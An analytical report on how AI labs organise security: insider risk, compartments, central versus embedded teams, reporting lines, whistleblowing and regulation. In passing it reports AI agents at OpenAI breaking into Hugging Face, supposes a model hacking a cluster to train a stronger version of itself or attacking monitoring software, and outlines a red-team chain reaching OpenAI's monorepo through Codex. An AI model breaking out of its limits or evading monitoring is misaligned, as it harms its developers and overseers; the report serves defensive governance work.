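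Senior people are the hardest to protect in this way. If an insider-risk team can't investigate its own bosses, some of the most valuable targets are left unprotected. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma, said that by the time security staff raise concerns, an executive may be too emotionally involved with a suspected spy to listen. He recommended teaching executives to recognise manipulation and giving others a way to step in.

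### What the hiring figures count

In November 2026, Reuters compiled figures on counterintelligence hiring from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. As Ma reports them, Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

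Ma clearly describes people hired, while Huxiu's wording for the same numbers could also mean vacancies, which can stay open for months, as one at Apollo Research apparently did. The figures also don't show how many people left, or what share of each company's staff the new hires made up. So they are decent evidence that both labs sharply increased their recruitment, but not that their insider-risk teams more than doubled.

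The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI had dismissed some of its insider-risk team (Zafar, *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*). OpenAI confirmed this and said that it faced a wider range of threats as it grew. It may have wanted people with different skills. Huxiu notes that OpenAI asked for three years' experience when it advertised for an insider-risk investigator in early 2024, but recently asked for at least eight years and an American security clearance when it advertised for a senior investigator. The second job is more senior, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it fits OpenAI's explanation.

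Former intelligence officers are also in short supply. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk consultancy, told Reuters that demand exceeded the number of people with relevant experience. A small lab can't outbid OpenAI for them, but it can give its security lead some training in insider cases and keep an outside investigator on call.

### Closed projects and closed buildings

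Compartmentalisation limits what any one insider can give away. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices, according to Gülen. The company calls this "information tenting". It also moved some technology onto offline computers and put fingerprint readers on certain rooms. By November 2026, Constantin reports, OpenAI had turnstiles and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab had its own building, which other employees could not enter. Even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit.

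Limiting how many people know a secret can make a leak much less likely. As a rough illustration, suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 63% if 1,000 people know the secret and about 5% if only 50 do.

Now suppose the lab divides its 1,000 staff into 20 projects of 50 people, each with its own secret. The chance that some secret leaks during the year is still 63%, because the same 1,000 people are just as likely to talk, but a typical leak now exposes one project instead of all 20. Compartments therefore reduce the size of leaks more than their frequency. They also help investigators, who have 50 people to consider instead of 1,000.

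The calculation assumes that nobody knows more than one secret, but executives, the engineers who run the cluster and the security team often need access to many projects. If a lab builds 20 compartments and gives 100 people access to all of them, each of those people can expose everything. Keeping that group small and monitoring it most closely does more good than adding another compartment. Security staff should be subject to the same logs and approvals as everyone else, preferably with someone outside the team checking them.

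Compartments don't prevent some kinds of copying. Gülen links OpenAI's stricter rules to DeepSeek's release of a model in January 2025, which OpenAI said had relied on distillation, meaning training one model on the answers of another. Anyone with an account can collect answers, so a fingerprint reader on an office door doesn't prevent distillation. To counter it, the lab needs to detect suspicious patterns of use among its customers. The offices are still worth securing because people inside them know how to build the next model.

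Closed projects also reduce productivity more than guarding weights does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that protecting insights restricts far more of the working day than locking down one file. At the highest security levels, this can include limits on researchers' travel and communication. Two teams may spend months solving the same problem without knowing it. A research manager who can see into both projects could spot the overlap, and the security lead should include such a person when drawing the boundaries. A security specialist who doesn't follow the research might separate two groups that need to talk every day, or put the key idea in a restricted compartment and its obvious explanation in an open one.

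### Whether security chiefs prevent breaches

Comparing organisations that have a CISO with those that don't can give the wrong answer about whether CISOs reduce breaches, because firms with the most to lose are more likely to appoint one.

In a hypothetical group of 200 firms, attackers target 100 heavily and mostly ignore the other 100. Without a CISO, a targeted firm has a 30% chance of a breach each year and an ignored one has a 6% chance. A CISO cuts both risks by a third, to 20% and 4%. If 80 of the targeted firms but only 20 of the ignored ones have a CISO, the 100 firms with a CISO will suffer an average of 16.8 breaches a year between them, and the 100 without will suffer 10.8. Comparing these totals would suggest that CISOs increase breaches, even though they lower the risk at every firm that has one.

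Differences in detection make the comparison even more misleading. If firms with a CISO discover 90% of their breaches and the others discover half, the recorded figures become about 15 and 5. Firms also often appoint a CISO just after a breach, which associates the post with breaches it did not cause. Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Careful managers may both hire a CISO and keep their company's software up to date, and the CISO will then get credit for the effects of both.

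Researchers can adjust for size, industry and past breaches, but they can rarely observe how much attackers want what a firm holds. A more convincing study would compare firms that a new regulation required to appoint a CISO with similar firms just outside its scope. It would also need to count breaches that outsiders discovered, so that better detection did not look like worse security. Even then, the average effect at banks or hospitals might not apply to a lab whose main worry is a single theft by a foreign state. Such thefts are rare and often secret, so a lab could go ten years without a known breach and still not know whether its CISO was effective. It would find out much sooner from timed tests, such as the attempt to remove a dummy file.

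## Central teams, embedded specialists and mixed structures

A lab with several security specialists must decide where to place them. They can form one central team that serves the whole lab, or each can join a research team as an embedded security engineer. In a mixed structure, a central team builds shared tools and sets rules, while research teams own their systems and are responsible for following the rules. In *Introducing our new book "Building Secure and Reliable Systems"*, Royal Hansen (2020), Google's vice-president of security engineering, recalled seeing organisations of many sizes struggle with this choice.

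### One request under three designs

Suppose a research team wants a new cluster to test how well AI agents can break into practice networks. The agents will write and run their own code, and they need to download libraries as they work. The team plans to use the lab's package server, which holds approved libraries for every cluster and can reach the internet. An agent that took over that server could use it to reach the internet too. A good reviewer would notice this and give the cluster its own server with a fixed set of libraries.

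With a central team, the researchers file a request and the next free specialist reviews it. The specialist has probably seen the package server in many other designs and knows that it can reach the internet, but may know little about the experiment. If the request describes the agents as "evaluation jobs", the specialist may treat them like ordinary programs and approve the usual set-up. If the queue is three weeks long, the researchers may never file a request and instead run the agents on a cluster they already have.

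An embedded engineer hears about the experiment while it is still an idea, and knows that the agents will look for ways around any obstacle. But another team runs the package server, and that team's embedded engineer may have connected it to the internet last month. Each engineer made a reasonable decision about one team's systems, but nobody checked how those systems connect. An embedded engineer who reports to the head of the research team may also find it hard to delay the experiment. If the engineer is on holiday, there may be no review.

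In the mixed design, the central team maintains a template for isolated clusters, with a separate package server and no route to the internet. The research team fills in the number of machines, the accounts and the running time, and software checks the result. A central specialist reviews the request only if the researchers want something the template doesn't allow. This works if the researchers recognise that their experiment is risky and choose the isolated template over the ordinary one. It can still fail if the template's designers never considered agents that attack the monitoring software, and each team assumes the other has considered them. A fault in the template will also appear in every cluster built from it, although the central team can fix them all together.

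Experiments also change after approval. If the researchers give their agents a new tool a month later, an embedded engineer will probably hear about it and a central reviewer probably won't. An automatic check will catch the change only if it alters the cluster's configuration.

Central teams have an advantage when requests arrive unevenly. Suppose a lab has six research teams and six specialists, each of whom can finish one review a week. The week starts without a backlog, and each team has a one in three chance of sending two requests and otherwise sends none. If each team has its own embedded specialist, half of the requests have to wait, even though on average four of the six specialists have nothing to review. If the specialists share the work, only about 6% have to wait.

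This advantage disappears if central reviewers need much longer to understand each experiment. If each review took twice as long, they could finish three a week while an average of four arrived, so the queue would keep growing. But few small labs could afford a specialist for every team. If a lab with twelve research teams embedded its two specialists in one team each, ten teams would have none.

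### How Google divides the work

Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) gives the fullest public account of a mixed structure. In *Understanding Roles and Responsibilities*, Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues describe a central security team that works as a peer of product engineering, under a vice-president who is also an engineer. They hope this makes the team an ally of the engineers while leaving it independent enough to raise problems. The central team reviews designs, audits products, sets company-wide policy and builds common tools. Security champions put the policy and tools into practice in the product teams. Android and Chrome are complex enough to have their own security teams, each of which is responsible for the whole product's security and sets its standards.

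One of the chapter's examples shows why the central team shouldn't do everything itself. A company has six products, each behind 20 firewalls. If the central team configures all 120 firewalls, it has to understand all six products, which leads to delays and eventually to faults. The chapter suggests that the central team instead run an automated system that checks, approves and applies changes proposed by the product teams. The product teams then decide what their products need, while the specialists decide what the system will accept. The template for risky clusters divides the work in much the same way.

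Adkins and colleagues would still leave some jobs entirely to specialists, such as writing encryption software and building complicated login systems. The password experiments at Bonn support this, because many capable programmers chose methods that only looked secure.

The chapter also describes how a badly placed central team fails. If it can't require other teams to change anything, it will keep seeing the same failures. Product teams may treat it as a barrier and launch things quietly to avoid it. The central team may also work slowly because it lacks documentation or can't read the code. Not being able to read the code could be a serious problem in a lab with strict compartments, where a specialist without clearance for a project would have to review its cluster from a description.

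Google's closest case to the risky cluster is App Engine, a service that lets customers run their own code on Google's machines. In *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, Adkins explains that the security team could have judged it too dangerous, since a customer might try to break out and attack Google's systems. Instead, security and product engineers worked together to build several layers of protection, and Google launched the service. Adkins also argues that reviewers who lack the context to judge a change should be able to decline the review or pass it on. A central specialist who has never worked with AI agents could then send the request to someone who has, instead of approving it to shorten the queue.

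This is Google's account of its own practice, and it doesn't compare Google's results with those of companies organised differently. Adkins and colleagues write that there is no right or wrong configuration, and doubt that theirs would suit a bank or a public utility. Neither chapter discusses Google DeepMind, the AI lab that Google formed three years after the book came out. Most of the examples concern products that last for years, while a research cluster may exist for only a month. Still, Adkins and colleagues think many parts of the design work in smaller organisations. A ten-person lab doesn't need three layers of security staff, but its only security specialist could build a safe template for the researchers to use.

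### Chrome's own security team

Chrome began with distributed responsibility for security and later acquired a dedicated team. Tabriz writes in *Case Study*, another chapter of the book, that the browser launched in 2008 without its own security team and relied on knowledgeable engineers, with advice from Google's central team and outside firms. Within two weeks, several critical buffer overflows came to light. These are memory errors that can let an attacker run code on a user's computer. Tabriz blames many of the early flaws on developers writing C++ code under time pressure.

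A year after the launch, Google set up a dedicated Chrome team from central staff and new recruits. In 2010, Chrome began rewarding outsiders who reported flaws, and it received a flood of reports. Chrome's few engineers didn't yet know all the code the browser had inherited from an older project, so the security team learned it and fixed many of the flaws itself. Tabriz thinks this shaped the team permanently. Specialists who only report flaws may forget how hard it is to write code without flaws, and other engineers may come to resent them.

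The early trouble doesn't prove that Chrome needed a dedicated team sooner. Any new browser will have flaws, and Tabriz doesn't report how many Chrome had before and after the change. The first version also confined the code that displays web pages to a sandbox, a restricted environment that kept a malicious page from taking over the computer. So the shared arrangement produced a good design but missed ordinary programming errors. This fits the earlier distinction between design work, where one good effort can be enough, and the search for flaws, where total effort matters.

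The dedicated team seems to have been most valuable for long projects. In 2012, it began Site Isolation, a project to stop one website's code from stealing another's data. The team expected the work to take a year, but it took more than five. To keep it going, team members repeatedly explained to senior managers why it mattered and why it was late. A lone security engineer inside a research team would probably have had to give up much sooner. Rebuilding a lab's clusters so that experiments can't reach one another could be a similar project.

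The Chrome team also stayed connected to the rest of Google through yearly meetings with the central team and other embedded teams. The team still exists. According to Chromium's *Chrome Security 2026 Q1 Update* (2026), it includes an AI Security team, which builds collections of attacks to test the defences of agents that browse the web. This shows Google applying its mixed design to AI in a product, though not in frontier research.

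### Central decisions and breaches at universities

Che-Wei Liu, Peng Huang and Henry Lucas followed 504 American universities over four years and found that those with centralised IT decisions tended to have fewer breaches, according to Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020). This was particularly true of public universities and those that did a lot of research.

Centralised decisions also helped more where a university used a wide mix of platforms, applications and suppliers, even though each department knows its own unusual systems best. The researchers' explanation is that a single department can rarely afford a security specialist, while a central office can hire several and share them. A central office that finds a weakness in one department can also warn all the others and send out a fix.

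Maryland Smith Research doesn't give the size of the effect, so a lab can't use its account to weigh fewer breaches against slower research. The study mostly measures whether a breach occurred in a given year, since only one of its 1,278 yearly records showed two breaches. A stolen laptop could count as much as the loss of a whole database. Selection and uneven detection could also distort the result, as they do in comparisons of firms with and without a CISO.

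Part of the benefit of a central office may also come from making systems more alike. *The Role of Enterprise Systems Sourcing on Cybersecurity Breaches* (Chu and Cavusoglu, 2025) reports fewer breaches at organisations that bought their main business software from fewer suppliers, and argues that compatible systems are easier to manage. Although a lab can't make all its experiments alike, it can give them the same login system, logs and network rules.

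Research universities resemble labs in that they hold valuable research, their groups expect independence, and their systems vary widely. But universities also hold students' financial records and social security numbers, which attract ordinary criminals, while a lab may worry most about one theft by a foreign state. The study measured who made decisions about IT in general, not which teams security specialists belonged to. A lab could decide centrally that every risky cluster must be isolated and still embed the engineers who build those clusters, so the study supports common rules more than it supports a central office of reviewers.

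An earlier version of the research, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), found that universities that outsourced their security were less likely to suffer a breach, after adjusting for which universities chose to outsource. Central control therefore doesn't have to mean a large permanent staff, which may interest small labs. However, outside firms that know how to protect student records may know much less about protecting a training recipe.

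### The dispute over the nuclear weapons laboratories

America's nuclear weapons laboratories, which contractors run for the US Department of Energy, have long faced the kind of spying that AI labs now fear. In March 1999, amid suspicions of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) to review their security. In *Findings* (1999), a chapter of its report *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, the board complained that so many layers of officials shared responsibility that "scores claim it, no one has enough to make a difference". The evidence didn't settle how much spies had taken, but the board thought the potential for major thefts had been substantial. It also found that officials defeated reforms by waiting for the energy secretary to leave, and the department had had nine secretaries in 22 years.

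The board concluded that the department couldn't reform itself. PFIAB's *Reorganization* proposed moving the weapons laboratories to a new agency, either largely separate within the department or fully independent, with its own budget and security chief. Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that this would create "a fiefdom within a kingdom of fiefdoms". He preferred a powerful security "czar" inside the department. According to PFIAB's *Assessments*, he had already announced a central security office reporting directly to him. Congress sided with the board and set up the semi-autonomous National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in 2000.

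That May, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons information went missing at Los Alamos. They reappeared more than a month later in an area that investigators had already searched twice. The department responded to the two scandals with strict new rules, some of which also applied to laboratories that did no secret work. Richardson then asked John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a commission on science and security.

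Hamre's commission reported in 2002. Its director, Anne Witkowsky, explains in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that the commission wanted each laboratory's director to be both chief scientist and chief security officer. It rejected a separate security budget run by somebody else. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Hamre described a loss of trust between scientists and security staff. Security staff believed scientists would protect secrets only if they had detailed rules, while scientists believed security staff cared more about showing compliance than about protecting secrets. Hamre wanted the department to guard a few sensitive "islands" of work well instead of spreading its protection over the whole "ocean".

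The two reports are closer than this suggests. The 1999 board wanted to separate the weapons laboratories from the rest of the department, but not security from research. It admired the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. There, the security chief set policy and checked that people followed it, but the managers of each programme had to carry it out and answered for any breach. Each satellite's budget included most of its security costs, and security officials had a vote equal to the programme manager's. PFIAB's *Additional Recommendations* similarly proposed that the new agency's security chief answer for policy and the laboratory directors for compliance, with independent oversight of both.

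Hamre's commission proposed putting one person in charge of both the department's and the NNSA's counterintelligence programmes, because evidence about a single spy could be split between them. AI labs have the same reason to keep insider-risk investigations central even if they embed other specialists.

The 1999 board and Hamre's commission disagreed mainly over which failure to fear more. The board had found that managers neglected security for decades, and it wanted an authority strong enough to make them change. The commission had seen the problems that arose when such an authority imposed the same rules on everyone. Either failure could occur at an AI lab, so the lab should consider which is more likely. It needs stronger central authority if its researchers ignore the security lead, and rules that fit the work if they spend days getting permission to use public data.

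Problems continued under the new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014) describes high-profile security lapses and soaring costs, which a panel advising Congress traced to long-standing problems in the nuclear weapons culture. AIP's *Hearing Underscores Problems at the National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014) reports testimony from the panel's co-chair, Norman Augustine, that the NNSA experiment had failed "as implemented". The panel recommended moving the agency back under the Department of Energy, as Exchange Monitor's *Governance Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE* reported. A review released by the department (2024) found that decisions on accepting risk had moved from the laboratories to NNSA headquarters, where officials emphasised compliance. This made people at several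 levels reluctant to take risks.

Congress created the agency without settling who decided what, so this history doesn't show that separate authority can't work. An AI lab also has far fewer layers of oversight. In 1999, Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, answered to a local office of about 55 officials, which answered to a regional one of about 1,300, and several offices in Washington also monitored its contracts. But an AI lab can make the same mistake if it creates a central security team without stating who can accept the risks of a new cluster. The researchers, their manager and the security lead may then each think the decision is theirs, or someone else's.

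### OpenAI's Preparedness team

The choice between one team and several also arises in risk assessment. OpenAI's Preparedness team judged whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. This is mainly safety work, but it overlaps with security when a model can break into computers.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial on 18 August. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not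 withdraw its report. TNW points out that both accounts describe the same main practical change, the division of the work by subject, though they differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists.

The case for putting one team in charge is that somebody has to see how the dangers combine. Suppose a model is fairly good at breaking into computers and fairly good at improving other models. The cybersecurity and self-improvement leads might each place it just below their danger threshold. Someone who read both assessments might worry that the model could break into a computing cluster and use it to train a stronger version of itself. A single team can also apply the same standard of evidence to every subject, and outsiders know whom to question.

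Warnings from a separate team can go unread, which is the main argument for placing analysts beside engineers. Analysts placed there also learn sooner how a model is changing and which tests have become too easy for it. When OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again. Its head of safety is leaving*. TNW also argues that plenty of security organisations have moved analysis closer to engineering and called it an improvement, though it names none.

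Later events aren't enough to decide between the two. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a critical threshold. So OpenAI could still recognise a serious danger after the reported change, but it didn't say who made the decision. The assessment may also have begun under the old arrangement.

Separate teams also seem easy to dissolve. OpenAI ended its Superalignment team in 2024 after both leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team later that year when its leader resigned. Chrome's security team, by contrast, has worked alongside the browser's engineers for about 17 years. The comparison is loose, because a browser needs security fixes every week, while a team that studies future dangers may have little to show for a year's work. But a lab that relies on a separate team should at least make sure the team's duties pass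 to a named person if its leader leaves.

OpenAI describes a mixed structure, with specialists for each subject under a single head of safety. Whether this keeps the advantages of having one owner depends on what Jain's office does. If the office only collects three reports, nobody may notice a danger that none of them covers. Jain needs staff who compare the assessments, can ask for new tests, and understand enough of each subject to know when a specialist has missed something.

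## Who can slow research for the sake of security

A specialist who notices a danger can only recommend a delay unless the lab has given someone the power to order one. When security rules conflict with deadlines, as they regularly do, the outcome depends on who can stop the work, who can overrule that person, who formally accepts the risk, and whether the rules also apply to the lab's leaders.

### What a veto consists of

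Suppose a lab plans to start testing a new model's hacking skills on Monday. On Friday, a security engineer finds that the test cluster can reach the internet and says that closing the gap will take a week. If the test requires the engineer's approval, it waits, but if the engineer has to persuade a manager to stop it, it may already be running when the manager reads the message. The same engineer with the same information has far more influence when approval is required. A lab can build this requirement into its access system by issuing no credentials for the cluster until someone from security has approved the design.

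Someone must also be able to overrule the engineer, because neither security nor research weighs the whole cost. Suppose a week's delay costs the lab $2 million, while leaving a security gap open has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million incident. The expected loss is $5 million, so the lab should wait. A research chief whose reputation depends on release dates might go ahead, because they feel the full cost of the delay but only a fifth of the expected loss, or $1 million. A security lead who answers only for incidents would insist on waiting even if the chance were 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss only $50,000. The final decision should belong to someone who answers for both delays and incidents. This is usually the chief executive for a launch, but can be a much more junior manager for a routine access request.

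Overruling a security veto should also take some effort. If an informal remark is enough, the veto is only advice. If the person who overrules it has to sign a risk acceptance with an end date and send the board a copy, they will probably do it only when they have a good case. The board can also use these copies to track how often the security lead is overruled. A lead who loses nine disputes out of ten has little real authority, but a record with no losses may mean that the lead is avoiding difficult disputes.

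Executives need the same limits, and one simple rule is that nobody approves their own exception. If the chief executive wants a copy of the weights on a laptop, a board member has to approve it. RAND's fourth security level requires a team that can refuse to compromise on security, but that power has little effect if the most powerful person at the lab can ignore the refusal.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

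Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board, beginning before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Some employees felt that this made little difference and concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They thought that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

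One of their main worries was the company's monorepo, a single repository that held most of its code. Anyone with access could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of the sources said that researchers' changes to internal testing tools did not always go through a security review, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026).

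One of the best-known warnings about security followed a theft at OpenAI. In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where staff discussed new technology and took details of its designs, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer information was missing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager who worked on the safety of future AI, then sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

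OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the decision politically motivated. OpenAI said it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure, though it disagreed with many of his later claims. Outsiders can't determine why he lost his job, but the memo shows that the board received a specific warning about state-backed theft more than three years before OpenAI's large security effort of 2026.

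Another warning came months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when two employees emailed senior executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. This account is better supported than most of the others because the newspaper saw the messages. It is less clear that the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped the agents.

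Outside researchers have since found some support for the complaint about the monorepo. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how a team from the security start-up Hacktron started with a flaw in OpenAI's public forum and reached the monorepo in under 72 hours. With help from Anthropic's Claude, they combined two vulnerabilities to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those accounts gave them access to the monorepo through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading any source code. The test shows that an outsider could reach the repository through one employee's account, but not how much a thief would have learned there.

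OpenAI rejected the view that it had neglected security. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company was among the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". The company added that the monorepo contains only part of its code and no model weights, that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Much of this is compatible with what the employees said, since a company can spend heavily on security and still put a release date first when the two conflict.

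The employees' account also has limits. Reuters' sources were anonymous, and people are more likely to talk to a reporter if their warnings failed than if they led to a quiet repair. Radar Digital points out that the testimony doesn't establish how serious the weaknesses are now, or that every old warning went unanswered. No one has shown that these practices helped an engineer accused of planting a recording device in an executive meeting room.

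### A quarter of the engineers

In August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face breach, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, one source told Reuters. OpenAI described the effort slightly differently, saying that 25% of its product engineers took part in a security sprint, a short period of finding and fixing weaknesses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

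The sprint and the reassignment are probably the same event, although a reassignment could be permanent. If a quarter of a company's 400 product engineers spent six weeks on security, they would do 600 weeks of work, about as much as 12 people do in a year. That could clear a long list of known faults, but it would not provide anyone to review next year's experiments, and the faults would gradually return if the engineers went back to the same deadlines.

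On 2 November, OpenAI announced another sprint, which will include researchers from Cathedral, the firm that had tested Anthropic's suppliers. It gave no start date. OpenAI also plans to more than quadruple its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws. In the Business Standard story, independent researchers also said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of flaws. Larger rewards may help with this problem and will attract more reports, but acting on them means interrupting other work.

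The timing suggests that the breach changed OpenAI's priorities after years of warnings had not, although other pressures may have contributed. It also suggests that the power to slow other work lay with Sottiaux, who could decide what hundreds of engineers would do next, rather than with the employees who could describe the weaknesses to the board.

### Whom the security lead reports to

A security lead usually gets the power to slow research through a manager, so it matters who that manager is. The main options are the chief executive, the head of research or infrastructure, and a committee of the board. The comparison below is based on their incentives and a few cases because measured results for labs are lacking.

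The chief executive can weigh a research delay against the risk of theft, controls the research and security budgets, and can settle a dispute the same day. Apollo Research seems to have wanted something like this when it made its planned security post more senior and had it report to the chief executive instead of the chief operating officer. The main problem in a large company is that the chief executive may have little time for security. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. A security lead may well get more help from an attentive executive one level down. But that executive has to argue with colleagues of equal rank, so the lead needs a guaranteed way to take a serious dispute to the chief executive.

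A head of research or infrastructure understands the systems and controls the engineers who can repair them. Sottiaux's reassignment shows how quickly such a person can act. Putting security under that person also makes it harder for researchers to treat it as somebody else's problem, which is partly why Hamre's commission wanted each nuclear laboratory's director to be its chief security officer too. But it creates a conflict of interest, because a security lead who finds a fault in the boss's most important project has to ask the person who decides their pay to miss a deadline.

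Board members are less involved in the release schedule and can replace the chief executive, but they act slowly. If a committee meets four times a year, a problem waits an average of six and a half weeks for the next meeting. Directors also depend on managers for most of their information. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, with the former NSA director Paul Nakasone as a member. After the Hugging Face breach, the company said this committee was overseeing its review, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). A committee can oversee a review that lasts several weeks, but it is too slow to handle a request to open a cluster to the internet by Friday.

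In a large lab, a reasonable compromise is for the security lead to report to the chief executive, or to another executive who isn't responsible for release dates. The lead would also meet the board committee regularly without other managers present, and only the committee could approve the lead's dismissal. In a nonprofit with ten staff, the director and one named trustee can fill these roles. Either way, the board should have to answer serious warnings in writing by a set date. OpenAI's employees could already talk to their board, and some still came away thinking that speed came first.

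### When secrecy rules discourage warnings

Staff also have to know whom they can warn without losing their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, it denied dismissing them over their safety concerns but gave no more specific explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

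The researchers give a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three say he removed sensitive details from material before he shared it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

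In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the working norms of the time. They write that staff could disagree openly and draw on outside experts. Wang, for example, had coined the term "pacing", which a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees then made popular. Their main complaint is that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

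Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule that most of their colleagues also ignored. For everyone else at the company, the uncertainty matters more than which account is right, because people who don't know which messages were the problem may stop giving warnings. Suppose ten people know about a weakness and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%.

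A lab can make its secrecy rules more precise, but it can't safely drop them, because an employee who says they are consulting an expert may be giving away a training recipe. For each outside evaluator, staff need a list of what they can share, a channel that keeps a record, and a named person who answers questions about unclear cases within a day. Unlike disappearing messages, a record lets an investigator compare what someone sent with the list and lets an honest researcher prove what they did.

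In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments had little effective oversight of them.

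### What outside rules require

Outside rules could help a security lead whose chief executive is under pressure to hurry. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. If he is right, giving the veto to someone else in the same company will have a limited effect, since everyone senior enough to use it fears the same rivals. A rule that binds all the companies puts a careful company at less of a disadvantage.

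The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to settling who is responsible. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, companies should state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. They should also give oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and make a senior executive responsible for monitoring severe risks. That executive may not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. The code does not give the executive the power to stop a launch.

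Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply to them either way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and controls catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the policy. The law leaves the choice of a responsible officer to the company. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns in less than an hour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling,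 Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is also unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

SB 53 may do more for people who give warnings. It forbids companies to retaliate against employees who work on the risk of serious incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone in the company who can address it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors every quarter what was reported. The law may not protect a product engineer who notices that too many people can read the monorepo. It also doesn't cover conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR, so researchers in Korbak's position still depend on the company's own procedures.

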